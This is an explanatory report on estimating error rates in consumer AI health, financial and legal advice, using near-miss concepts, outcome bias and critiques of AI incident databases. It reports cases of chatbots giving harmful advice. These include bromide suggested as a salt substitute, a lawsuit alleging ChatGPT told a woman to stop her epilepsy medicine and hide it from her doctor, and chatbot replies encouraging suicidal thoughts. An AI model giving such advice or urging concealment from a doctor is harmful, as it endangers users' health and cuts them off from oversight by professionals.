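# Detecting near misses in consumer AI advice when most errors cause no visible harm

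## How a wrong answer becomes a reported harm, or disappears

Consumer AI advice is the guidance that AI systems give members of the public on their own health, money and legal affairs. The system may be a general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or the AI summary above a page of search results. The deployer is the organisation that offers the system to the public and holds the records of its conversations. A deployer needs to know how often the advice is wrong or leaves out something essential. This error rate is the number of errors divided by all advice conversations in a stated period, including those nobody complained about. Whether an answer counts as an error depends on what anyone could have known when the system gave it, not on what happened to the user afterwards. Errors defined this way are hard to find because most of them hurt nobody, so nobody mentions them.

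In one case that did come to light, a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history read about the dangers of sodium chloride, or table salt, and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He then went to an emergency department, worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. According to *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by physicians at the hospital, he had bromism, a poisoning by bromide salts that doctors knew well a century ago but now rarely see. His blood bromide was more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

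The hospital could easily have missed the link to ChatGPT. On arrival the man mentioned no medicines or supplements. His doctors, with help from Poison Control, suspected bromide because of a strange chloride reading, but he didn't explain where he got the idea to take it until he was improving. The doctors never obtained the conversation, so nobody can say exactly what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. They think the answer he read probably concerned some other use, such as cleaning.

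Many people now talk to chatbots about health. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI chatbots for health information or advice in the past year. In a later KFF poll, 29% said they did so at least monthly. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults in a June Pew Research Center survey used chatbots for health. A quarter of all adults told Pew that they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of, Seeing a Doctor* (2026) gives a lower figure of one adult in four, or more than 66 million people, from a survey in the last three months of 2025. *Americans Turning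 to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, written by Raynes and Maese for the pollster Gallup, reports from the same survey that 61% of these users had gone to general chatbots and 55% to AI tools inside web search. None of these figures would include people who read a search summary without thinking of it as AI.

Deployers' own counts are even larger because they cover the whole world. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that health questions made up more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, or billions a week, and came from about a quarter of its 800 million regular users. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported more than 300 million people asking health questions each week. Even if each of them had only one health conversation and one answer in a thousand was wrong, there would be 300,000 errors a week.

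### The chain from answer to report

Before a wrong answer turns up anywhere as a reported harm, six things have to happen:

1. The answer is wrong.
2. The user sets out to follow it.
3. Nobody catches it in time, neither the user on second thoughts nor a relative, a pharmacist or a doctor.
4. Harm follows.
5. Someone links the harm to the AI.
6. Someone reports it.

If the chain breaks at any point after the first, the deployer never hears about the error. In the West Health survey, only 4% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days strongly trusted its accuracy, and about a third distrusted it. Yet 14% of these users said the AI's advice had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider. When the advice was wrong, they had followed it and skipped seeing the person most likely to notice the error.

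Professionals get a chance to catch many errors. KFF found that 58% of people who had asked an AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Adults under 30 were less likely to follow up. In that group, 36% had asked about physical health and 21% had asked but not followed up, so well over half of those who asked did not see a provider about it. A follow-up catches an error only if the patient mentions the advice and the doctor recognises the mistake. Users also spot some errors themselves. In the West Health survey, 11% of recent users said an AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, though laypeople can misjudge safe advice as unsafe or fail to notice when advice is unsafe.

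An error that someone catches is a near miss. If a user acts on an error and escapes harm by luck, it is a no-harm event. A deployer that waits for reports of harm misses both. How often an uncaught error causes harm depends heavily on the question, since a wrong dose is more likely to hurt someone than a wrong fact about vitamins.

Even when a wrong answer leads to harm, someone has to connect the harm with the chatbot, which is hard because illness, debt and lost court cases have many ordinary causes. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter describes a study of Danish psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025 that found 38 cases of harm from chatbot use. Such a search can find a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Sometimes the family makes the connection. In November 2026, Tzur Gueta's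 *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor") reported a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle. They allege that she died after following a ChatGPT plan to stop her epilepsy medicine, and that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor. No court has yet tested these allegations, and the case is public only because her parents pursued it.

The last step, reporting the harm, is also weak. Makers of medicines and medical devices must follow reporting rules in the UK and many other countries, but Reiter points out that no comparable requirement covered chatbots when he wrote. He adds that most people have never heard of the websites that collect reports of such incidents.

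The whole chain fits in one line of arithmetic:

expected reports = N × e × f × u × h × k × r

N is the number of advice conversations and e is the error rate. Next, f is the share of errors that users set out to follow, u the share of those that nobody catches, h the share of uncaught errors that do harm, k the share of harms that someone links to the AI, and r the share of linked harms that someone reports. Each share applies only to the cases that got through the step before it, so r, for instance, is not the chance that someone reports any given error.

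### One report, two error rates

In an invented example, a deployer handles 1,000,000 advice conversations and 4% of the answers are wrong, which makes 40,000 errors. Users set out to follow 30% of these, or 12,000. Someone catches half of those, leaving 6,000, and 2% of the remainder do harm, affecting 120 people. Somebody links one in five of those harms, or 24, to the AI, and 5% of the 24 lead to a report, so the expected number of reports is 1.2.

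In another example, with the other numbers unchanged, the error rate is 1% instead of 4%, and each uncaught error has an 8% chance of doing harm instead of 2%.

| Step (invented figures) | 4% of answers wrong | 1% of answers wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong answers | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Users set out to follow 30% | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Nobody catches half of those | 6,000 | 1,500 |
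| Harm follows | 120 (2%) | 120 (8%) |
| Someone links 20% to the AI | 24 | 24 |
| Someone reports 5% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Both deployers receive the same single report, although one gives four times as many wrong answers as the other, so even a careful reading of the report cannot distinguish them. A deployer knows N and can count the reports, but these determine only the product of the other six numbers. A high error rate with mostly trivial consequences can give the same product as a low error rate with dangerous consequences.

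Both systems harmed 120 people in that period, but they need different repairs. One deployer has a broad accuracy problem, and the other has a smaller number of dangerous answers to track down. The first system's 2% also depends on who is asking and about what. If next year's users ask more questions about drug doses, it could rise while the error rate stays the same.

The count also varies by chance. The 1.2 is an average, and if reports arrive independently, a deployer in this position would receive no reports in about 30% of such periods, one in 36%, and three or more in 12%, even with an unchanged system. Publicity can change the count further. If a widely read lawsuit doubled both the share of harms that people link to AI and the share of those that they report, expected reports would rise from 1.2 to 4.8. A manager watching the graph would conclude that the system had become four times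 worse, although its answers had not changed.

### How epidemiologists handle the same chain

Public health agencies have long had this problem with food poisoning. *About FoodNet*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes a "burden of illness pyramid". Some of the people exposed to a germ fall ill, some of the ill see a doctor, and some of those give a specimen. A laboratory tests some of the specimens and finds the germ in some of those, and the confirmed cases go to a health department. According to the review *Relevance of social and structural determinants of health to the food safety facet of the human right to food in the U.S.*, people seek care in an estimated 22% of foodborne illnesses and provide a specimen in fewer than 5%.

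Epidemiologists estimate the total number of cases from the number reported. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* starts from laboratory-confirmed cases and multiplies them by a correction for each step at which cases drop out. *Distribution, Burden, and Impact of Acute Gastroenteritis in Dominica, 2009-2010* estimates that Dominica had 3,080 cases in a year, while the health ministry received 11 laboratory-confirmed reports, or one for every 280 cases. For cases that doctors reported on symptoms alone, the ratio in the same year was one in six. A multiplier calculated for one reporting route therefore can't be applied to another.

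A deployer cannot use this method with reports alone. CDC's network surveys laboratories, physicians and the general population to find out where cases drop out, and a deployer would need similar surveys of its users and their doctors to calculate its multipliers. Even perfect multipliers for the last two steps would estimate only the number of harms. In the invented example, they would turn 1.2 reports into 120 injured people but would not count the 40,000 errors. But unlike a health department, which has no record of what everyone ate, a deployer has the conversations and can check the answers directly.

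### Some statistical vocabulary

An error rate needs a *denominator*, the number of occasions on which an error could have occurred. One error in a thousand conversations is a very different finding from one in a million. The denominator also has to be the right one, and even professionals make mistakes with this. West Health projects its 14% of recent users who skipped a visit to roughly 14 million Americans. But 14% of the 66 million who have ever used AI for health is only about 9 million, so the percentage and the projection cannot have the same denominator. The percentage is the safer figure to use.

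A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because observed cases differ systematically from unobserved ones. Bromide poisoning shows up in a blood test and makes a striking medical journal article, but someone who follows bad pension advice may not discover the mistake for twenty years, and may then blame the market. Collecting more reports does not correct the distortion if they all come through the same channel, because even a thousand of them will be skewed in the same way.

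A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate that accounts for chance variation in sampling. Statisticians construct a 95% interval so that, if they repeated the sampling many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. West Health reports a margin of at most 2.1 percentage points either way, so the interval around its 25% estimate runs at most from 22.9% to 27.1%. For a simple random sample of n cases in which a share p has some feature, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and halving it takes four times the sample. KFF's margin is 3 points for all 1,343 people in its March poll but 6 points for the 458 who had used AI for health. The interval covers only sampling variation. KFF's 32% has an interval of 29% to 35%, which does not overlap West Health's, so the two surveys probably differ because they asked different questions at different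 times.

If a deployer had experts check 1,000 randomly drawn conversations and they found 40 errors, the same formula would give an interval of about 2.8% to 5.2% for the error rate. That is narrow enough to distinguish the two invented systems, which a single report could not do.

For software that labels answers as wrong or sound, *sensitivity* is the share of wrong answers it flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound answers it leaves unflagged. The same terms apply to laboratory tests. In the salt case, the hospital's chloride test lacked specificity because it registered bromide as chloride and gave a falsely high reading. That reading helped point the doctors toward the right diagnosis, but false alarms are usually less helpful. If software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity checked the million conversations in the invented example, it would correctly flag 36,000 of the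 40,000 errors, but it would also flag 48,000 of the 960,000 sound answers. A deployer that counted every flag as an error would estimate an error rate of 8.4%, more than double the true 4%.

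## Errors, near misses and no-harm events

This arithmetic assumes that a reviewer can tell from reading an answer whether it was an error, even when it caused no harm. Hospitals have long had to make the same judgment. Wald and Shojania, in *Incident Reporting*, a chapter for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, use penicillin allergy to separate three kinds of event. In an adverse event, a patient takes penicillin and goes into anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. In a near miss, someone intercepts the order before the patient gets the drug. In a no-harm event, a patient with a documented history of anaphylaxis to penicillin gets a related antibiotic, such as a cephalosporin, and happens not to react.

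After a near miss, the patient is unharmed because a safeguard worked. The patient is equally well after a no-harm event even though every safeguard failed, and the next patient with the same allergy and the same prescription may be harmed.

These terms also apply to AI advice. A harmless error is any error that led to no harm. Many harmless errors are neither near misses nor no-harm events, because the user ignored the answer. A severe error is one that could plausibly cause death, lasting injury or ruinous loss if the user followed the advice, so an error can be both severe and harmless. Similarly, Wald and Shojania explain that the US hospital accreditor counts a lapse that hurt nobody as a "sentinel event" if a repeat would carry a significant chance of a serious outcome.

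Other writers use the words differently. Wu (2011), in *Near Miss with Bedside Medications*, counts every error without harm as a near miss and prefers the term "close call". *Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery* uses an even looser definition, which includes events that staff intercepted before *permanent* injury and so leaves room for temporary harm. Two published counts of near misses may therefore cover different kinds of events.

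In Wu's case, both luck and a catch helped prevent harm. A 77-year-old man left an emergency department with ten syringes of a blood thinner and, by mistake, a syringe of atropine, which speeds up the heart. The next day he tried to inject the atropine, but the syringe had no needle and the liquid squirted over his stomach. He phoned the pharmacist, who had him spell out the name on the box and told him to throw it away. The missing needle was luck, because the manufacturer had left it off so that staff could connect the syringe to a drip. He might have tried again if he hadn't phoned, so the call was a catch. An analyst could defend either label, and the choice doesn't affect the error rate.

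### The NCC MERP index

The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body, publishes a finer scale that sorts medication errors into nine categories (NCC MERP, 2022). These categories map onto the chain from advice to harm as follows.

| Category | Meaning in the index | Place on the chain for AI advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | Before any wrong answer |
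| B | An error that did not reach the patient | The user ignores the answer, or someone catches it before the user acts |
| C | An error that reached the patient and did no harm | The user acts on it and nothing happens |
| D | An error that reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or intervention to prevent it | The user acts on it and someone steps in |
| E | Temporary harm that needed intervention | Harm follows |
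| F | Temporary harm that needed a first or longer hospital stay | Harm follows |
| G | Permanent harm | Harm follows |
| H | Intervention needed to sustain life | Harm follows |
| I | Death | Harm follows |

A no-harm event falls in category C, or in D if a doctor had to check that the patient was well. A near miss falls in B if someone catches the error before the user acts, and in D if someone intervenes afterwards, for instance with an antidote. An error in the bromide poisoning case would fall in F, because the patient spent three weeks in hospital. For categories E, F, G and I, the index requires only that the error "may have contributed to" the harm, which suits AI advice because proof that an error caused harm is rare.

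A deployer would have to adapt the index in two ways. Its definition of harm covers pain and impairment of body or mind, so for financial and legal advice the definition must also include lost money and lost rights. The index also grades errors by the severity of their outcome, as NCC MERP explains in a note on the 2022 revision. A tenfold overdose that leaves a patient unharmed is therefore graded C, the same as a slightly mistimed vitamin pill. To find the dangerous answers among those that caused no harm, a deployer needs a separate grade for the harm each error could have caused.

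### Four answers that hurt nobody

A father asks how much fever medicine to give his child, and the chatbot gives a figure several times too high. The fever breaks before he opens the bottle. The answer is an error, and a severe one if that dose could have damaged the child's liver. It is not a near miss, because nobody noticed the mistake, or a no-harm event, because the father never acted on it. It would have been a near miss if he had checked the figure against the packet and seen the mistake.

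*A wrong dose that a pharmacist stops.* Another father gets the same answer and goes to buy the medicine. The pharmacist asks how much he plans to give and corrects him. This is a category B near miss. Each father's conversation adds one error to the deployer's count, because both got the same wrong answer.

A 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has pressure in his chest that spreads to his left arm. The chatbot blames a strained muscle and tells him to rest. He does, and the cause does turn out to be a strained muscle. The chatbot guessed the cause correctly, but its advice was still an error because those symptoms call for urgent medical help. Suppose, for illustration, that one in fifty people who send this message is having a heart attack, and that fifty people send it and get the same reply. A deployer that judged replies by their outcomes would expect to record one error and 49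 sound answers, even though all fifty replies were identical. Every reply was a severe error, and the 49 users who rested and recovered had no-harm events.

*A wrong savings limit that costs nothing.* A woman with 3,000 to save asks a chatbot how much she may pay into a tax-free account this year. The limit is 20,000, but the chatbot tells her 25,000. She pays in her 3,000 and owes no penalty. The best label for this error is no-harm event, since she relied on the figure and only her small savings protected her. Someone could object that she never really acted on the mistake, because it didn't change what she did. If she had mentioned the 3,000 in her question, it would also be odd to call her lucky, because anyone reading the conversation could see that the limit didn't matter to her. Either way, the answer counts as an error and belongs near the bottom of any severity scale. The label may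 not be final, because the same answer could cost her a penalty if she inherits money in the autumn and still remembers the 25,000 figure.

### Errors of omission

The chest pain reply was dangerous mainly because it left out a vital warning. Under the NCC MERP index, an error of omission does reach the patient, so it can never fall in category B. A nurse can intercept a wrong pill before it gets to the bedside, but there is nothing to intercept when a patient should have had a pill and didn't. Likewise, the omission has already reached a user who reads an answer without the warning. Someone can still prevent the harm, as when the man's daughter hears about his arm and drives him to hospital. That is a near miss, but the index would put it in category D.

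Every answer leaves out most of what could be said, so an auditor needs a test for which omissions matter. A workable test is whether a competent adviser, given the same conversation, would have included the point because the user could be seriously harmed without it. An answer that suggests replacing chloride with bromide and gives no health warning fails this test if the user might be planning to eat it, but might pass if the conversation is about cleaning products. Experts will sometimes disagree about whether an omission fails the test.

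Failing to ask a question can also be an omission. Someone with back pain asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe but doesn't mention taking warfarin, a blood thinner that makes bleeding more likely when combined with ibuprofen. The chatbot could have asked about other medicines or added a one-line warning about blood thinners. "What could be known" therefore has to include what a competent adviser would have learned by asking, but not facts that no reasonable question would have revealed.

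### Why advice should be judged by what was knowable

The decision researchers Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, give the core of the argument for ignoring outcomes. Applied to advice, it runs like this:

1. Advice comes before its outcome, so an adviser can use only the information available at the time, including the answers to questions it could have asked.
2. On that information, the same advice to people who look the same can end well for one and badly for another.
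3. A verdict on the advice should settle whether the adviser ought to have given it, and whether to give it to the next person who asks.
4. Facts that emerge only afterwards cannot settle either question, because the next person's outcome will be just as unknown.

Whether advice counts as an error should therefore depend on what was knowable when it was given, whether or not it led to harm. For example, if a chatbot recommends the standard dose of a common medicine and the user has an unforeseeable first allergic reaction, the user is harmed but the chatbot has not made an error.

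Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, and Baron and Hershey grant two exceptions to it. The first is that outcomes are fair evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. It is reasonable to suspect a bad decision after a space shuttle accident, for example. This exception matters little for AI advice, because the deployer has the conversation and can see everything the user typed. The second is that people can learn from outcomes about probabilities they were unsure of, just as they can learn how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it. If a symptom that doctors thought trivial keeps turning out to be serious, the standard for future answers should change, though last year's answers were still sound if nobody could have known.

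Courts may still have good reasons to consider outcomes. Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish people more for worse consequences, partly because the damage is evidence of how careless they were. A deployer measuring its error rate instead wants to learn how often its system gives bad answers.

### Outcome bias

People judging a decision find it hard to ignore the outcome, even when they agree that they should. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides on a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he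 died. Across all the matched pairs, the gap averaged 0.70. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

The other experiments tested possible justifications for this effect. In the second, 41 students also rated the importance of arguments for and against each decision, to test whether a death simply draws attention to the risks. That explained part of the effect for doctors' decisions about surgery, but not for patients' decisions or for medical tests. In the third, 40 people rated decisions about gambles. They knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the results, so the person choosing could not have had hidden knowledge. One man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of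 $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Ratings also fell when people learned that an option the chooser had rejected would have paid well.

In the fourth experiment, 29 people read that the doctor knew no more than they did and would not perform the operation. The analysis included only ratings from those who said the outcome should not affect that kind of rating. They still rated decisions 2.9 points higher on the 60-point scale when the outcome was good, and they predicted that lucky doctors would be more competent in future.

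The fifth experiment showed that the effect did not depend on seeing both versions of a case. Each of 111 students saw only one outcome and said whether they would let another student choose between decks of cards on their behalf. When the other student had first tried a deck of unknown composition and won, 13 became more willing and one less willing. When the other student had lost, three became more willing and 12 less willing. Yet the loser had made the better decisions, because it made sense to switch to the ordinary deck after a losing card, while the winner had switched away from a deck that had just begun to look good.

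These were small groups of students, but later work supports the result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and again found the bias. Experts also show it. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence that gave the outcome. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 5 or less meant insufficient.

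Doctors who check AI advice would probably make the same mistake. If they know which users came to harm, they will judge those answers too harshly and be too lenient with the rest, which are nearly all of the answers. Reviewers should therefore see only the conversation. The method also has to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Wald and Shojania point out that hindsight is less of a problem in investigations of near misses and no-harm events, because there is no injury to explain.

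### Lucky escapes that look like successes

Foam debris regularly struck NASA's space shuttles during launch, but no strike led to a disaster until the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, the management researchers Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied how people interpret such events. They call them near misses, but in Wald and Shojania's terms they are no-harm events, because disaster was avoided by chance rather than by someone catching the problem. In *Management Insights* (2008), a digest of the journal's articles, Dillon and Tinsley suggest that NASA's engineers and managers saw less risk in the foam with each successful flight.

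Dillon and Tinsley ran their experiments with students and with NASA managers and contractors. Participants judged project managers who had all made the same decisions. They rated a manager more highly, and as more deserving of promotion, when luck had saved the project than when the project had failed. In a second experiment, participants ran the daily operations of a simulated wheeled vehicle and could look up estimates of wheel damage. Everyone read the same failure data, as the online supplement to their article shows, but one group's briefing ended with an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information felt the situation was less risky and were more likely to choose the risky option.

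When the danger of an error is unknown, the fact that it caused no harm is weak evidence that the danger is small. If each uncaught error has a 2% chance of doing harm, twenty in a row will cause no harm about two times in three. If the chance is 8%, that will still happen about one time in five. A deployer that hears of no injuries after twenty such errors has learned a little about how dangerous they are, but nothing about how often its answers are wrong. It would be unwise to drop a warning or open the system to riskier questions because no injuries have been reported.

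### Whether harmless errors are worth counting

Some errors that never hurt anyone are barely worth an expert's time, so the solution is to grade errors by the harm they could plausibly cause, whether or not anyone was hurt. A wrong date in the history of a tax law will probably never harm anyone, and a deployer that gave it the same weight as a wrong insulin dose would waste money and learn little.

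For errors that could do harm, the objection depends on knowing in advance which ones won't. In the chest pain example, nothing in the 49 harmless replies distinguished them from the one that could kill. Ignoring them means waiting until a user is in danger before acting on the error. An AI system may also give much the same answer to thousands of people, so an error that happens to harm no one can reveal a fault that others will soon encounter.

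Harmless errors also provide more cases to learn from. Wald and Shojania report that near misses and no-harm events occur 3 to 300 times as often as adverse events, and Wu adds that the two appear to have very similar causes. That range is too wide to justify using a fixed ratio to estimate one count from the other. In a later article, Tinsley argues that organisations could use harmless errors to prevent disasters but often don't, sometimes because of poor leadership and sometimes because of ordinary psychology. In response to the complaint about cost, Wu says a hospital doesn't need to capture every close call, because a fraction of them can support a sound analysis.

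### Which errors leave a witness

For measurement, the main difference between a near miss and a no-harm event is who knows about it. When a pharmacist stops a wrong dose, at least two people know about the error and could report it. When a user takes the wrong dose and feels fine, usually nobody knows. As Wu observes, nobody attempts recovery when an error goes unnoticed, so there is no correction to remember or write down. Wald and Shojania warn that chart review can also completely overlook important errors that cause no injury. Omissions are especially hard to notice, because the user would have to know what the answer should have contained.

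In the hypothetical system with 40,000 errors, users set out to follow 12,000 of them, and someone caught 6,000 of those. Of the remaining 6,000, 120 did harm and 5,880 were no-harm events. Nobody noticed these no-harm events, so the only evidence of them is the conversations in the deployer's records.

The number of near misses also depends on how many people are there to catch errors. Suppose that users of the same system consult pharmacists and doctors less often, and the share of followed errors that someone catches falls from a half to a quarter. Near misses drop from 6,000 to 3,000, and at the same 2% risk the number of people harmed rises from 120 to 180. A deployer that tracked reported near misses would see them halve and might conclude that the system had become safer, although its error rate had stayed at 4% and 50% more people were being harmed.

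## What AI incident databases can and cannot count

Several public databases collect reports of AI failures from news stories and volunteers. They cover every deployer and include cases that a deployer might otherwise never hear about. But they are a poor guide to how often AI advice goes wrong, because most wrong answers never reach them and the entries they do hold are hard to combine into a total.

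### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Anyone can send in a news story through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed a copy from March 2025, which held 962 incidents backed by 4,743 reports. Most submitters had sent in one report, but a few had sent in hundreds each, and the busiest were current or former editors. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by about May 2026, 123 named people had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most of these people had come across an article and sent it in.

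The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead, as its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which involve actual harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The models label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles about an incident are labelled hazards, the event is recorded as a hazard. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, so a later article is likely to start a separate entry.

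The third database, AIAAIC, began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. The public can now propose cases through a form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, where AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in cases with demonstrable harm.

In mid-November 2026, the newest incident on the AI Incident Database's front page was number 1828, which suggests a total of roughly 1,800. Richards and colleagues put AIAAIC's collection in the hundreds in 2025. On 2 December, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from 14,530 in May. That is more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total, although Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw on much of the same news. The gap comes from how they collect and define entries.

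### Four filters

Before an event appears in one of these databases, four things usually have to happen:

1. Harm occurs, or comes close enough for someone to notice.
2. Someone links it to an AI system.
3. A journalist or a submitter finds it interesting enough to pass on.
4. An editor, or the OECD's software, accepts it.

Errors that hurt nobody almost always fail at the first step.

Mengesha and colleagues stress that the biases at each stage multiply. Suppose two kinds of harm are equally common, but sudden, dramatic harms have a one in two chance of passing each of the last three filters, while slow, dull ones have a one in ten chance. One in eight of the dramatic harms would reach the database, compared with one in a thousand of the dull ones, and a reader would conclude that the dramatic kind was 125 times as common.

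According to Mengesha and colleagues, a shocking chatbot reply in the US that goes viral and draws a company statement is among the events most likely to be recorded in an incident database. A credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is among the least likely. Bad pension advice would probably be among the least likely too.

The press's interests also change over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage rises for some, falls for others and fluctuates for the rest. A change in a theme's share may therefore reflect what editors chose to publish that year.

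The people who run a database also affect its count. The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to a limit in data collection rather than a real decline. Atherton (2026), reviewing the 148 incident numbers added from May to July, notes a cluster of reports from Kosovo and explains that the editorial process itself can produce such clusters. Some of the additions came from working through old news.

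Classifying incident reports better does not correct the sampling bias that comes from voluntary reporting. MIT runs a tracker that uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity of harm, but MIT warns users that some of this bias is inevitable.

### What a single entry can stand for

The AI Incident Database counts events of very different scale as one incident each. Of two entries from November 2026, Incident 1825 describes a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, that hit a stone wall and injured nobody, while Incident 1824 describes a romance scam in Taiwan whose organisers allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people.

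*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), co-written by the database's founder, explains why no simple counting rule would solve this. A popular chatbot can repeat the same failure thousands of times, even if it rarely makes things up. The paper suggests linking such repeats to a known incident as "variants". Editors also struggle to decide when a long-running harm began or ended, and whether it would have happened without the AI. Compulsory reporting would not fill every gap, because a company's logs may be incomplete or lost. The AI Incident Database records public allegations and does not rule on every claim, so a lawsuit can support an entry before any court has heard it.

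The OECD's monitor is even more mixed. The hazards it lists for 2 December 2026 include two that do not describe anything an AI system had done: a warning by Elon Musk that AI could lead to human extinction, and a talk in which the Greek prime minister cautioned students about deepfakes.

The OECD monitor also includes tests of chatbots, and its labels are inconsistent. In April 2026, it added *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds*, an entry about research at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. Chatbots gave incorrect diagnoses in more than 80% of cases when they received incomplete patient information. In May, it added *Study Finds AI Chatbots Frequently Give Inaccurate Medical Advice*, about research at Penn State in which roughly one in four answers to everyday health questions was wrong.

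Neither entry identifies a patient who was harmed. Studies like these usually give the chatbot written test cases, so a wrong diagnosis misleads nobody. Yet the April entry is labeled an AI incident, on the grounds of "realized harm", while the May entry is labeled a hazard because the article reported no actual harm. The software's explanation for the April label cites errors that "can cause harm", then treats the harm as real. Under the OECD's definitions, "hazard" is the better label for both.

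The two studies measured error rates, at least for their own test questions. The monitor counted each study as one entry, the same as the prime minister's talk.

### Counts as a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues accept most of these problems but argue that the counts are still useful as a "hard lower bound", because the true amount of harm cannot be smaller than the recorded amount. To go beyond this bound, they specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period, and then estimate the harm and the exposure separately.

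Their main example is a count of conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the AI encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. They call this a harm count, but it includes every bad reply, whether or not the user was hurt, so it is close to a count of errors. The AI Incident Database's matches included safety tests and general stories as well as individual cases.

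| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

By the estimates, the number of bad replies grew by about two thirds in a year because far more people were having these conversations, even though the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. Someone who looked only at the database entries would think the problem had grown six to ten times worse.

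The estimates are rough. They assume that users of every chatbot in the US match an OpenAI figure, that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. The share of bad replies comes from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, so it may be too high for ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. But even if the 2025 figure were a hundred times too high, there would still have been 40,000 bad replies, compared with six individual cases in the AI Incident Database.

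The table also shows that a count is not a lower bound until someone has read the entries and removed those that don't belong. The OECD monitor's 77 entries for 2025 yielded only three separate cases. In the AI Incident Database, the software that Mengesha and colleagues used put the number of harms for 2025 at between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of these came from two general stories, one of which was an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Such signs in a conversation do not mean that the chatbot replied badly.

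Mengesha and colleagues also argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a stable bias cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. But twice as many entries means twice as many events only if the database captures the same share of events in both periods. The individual cases in the AI Incident Database tripled while the estimated number of bad replies rose by two thirds, so the capture rate seems to have nearly doubled. Because the count rose only from two cases to six, chance could explain much of that change, as could the publicity around chatbot suicides. The OECD also switched to language models for classification in November 2024, almost exactly between the two years, and had to start relabelling its older entries.

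### What the law asks companies to report

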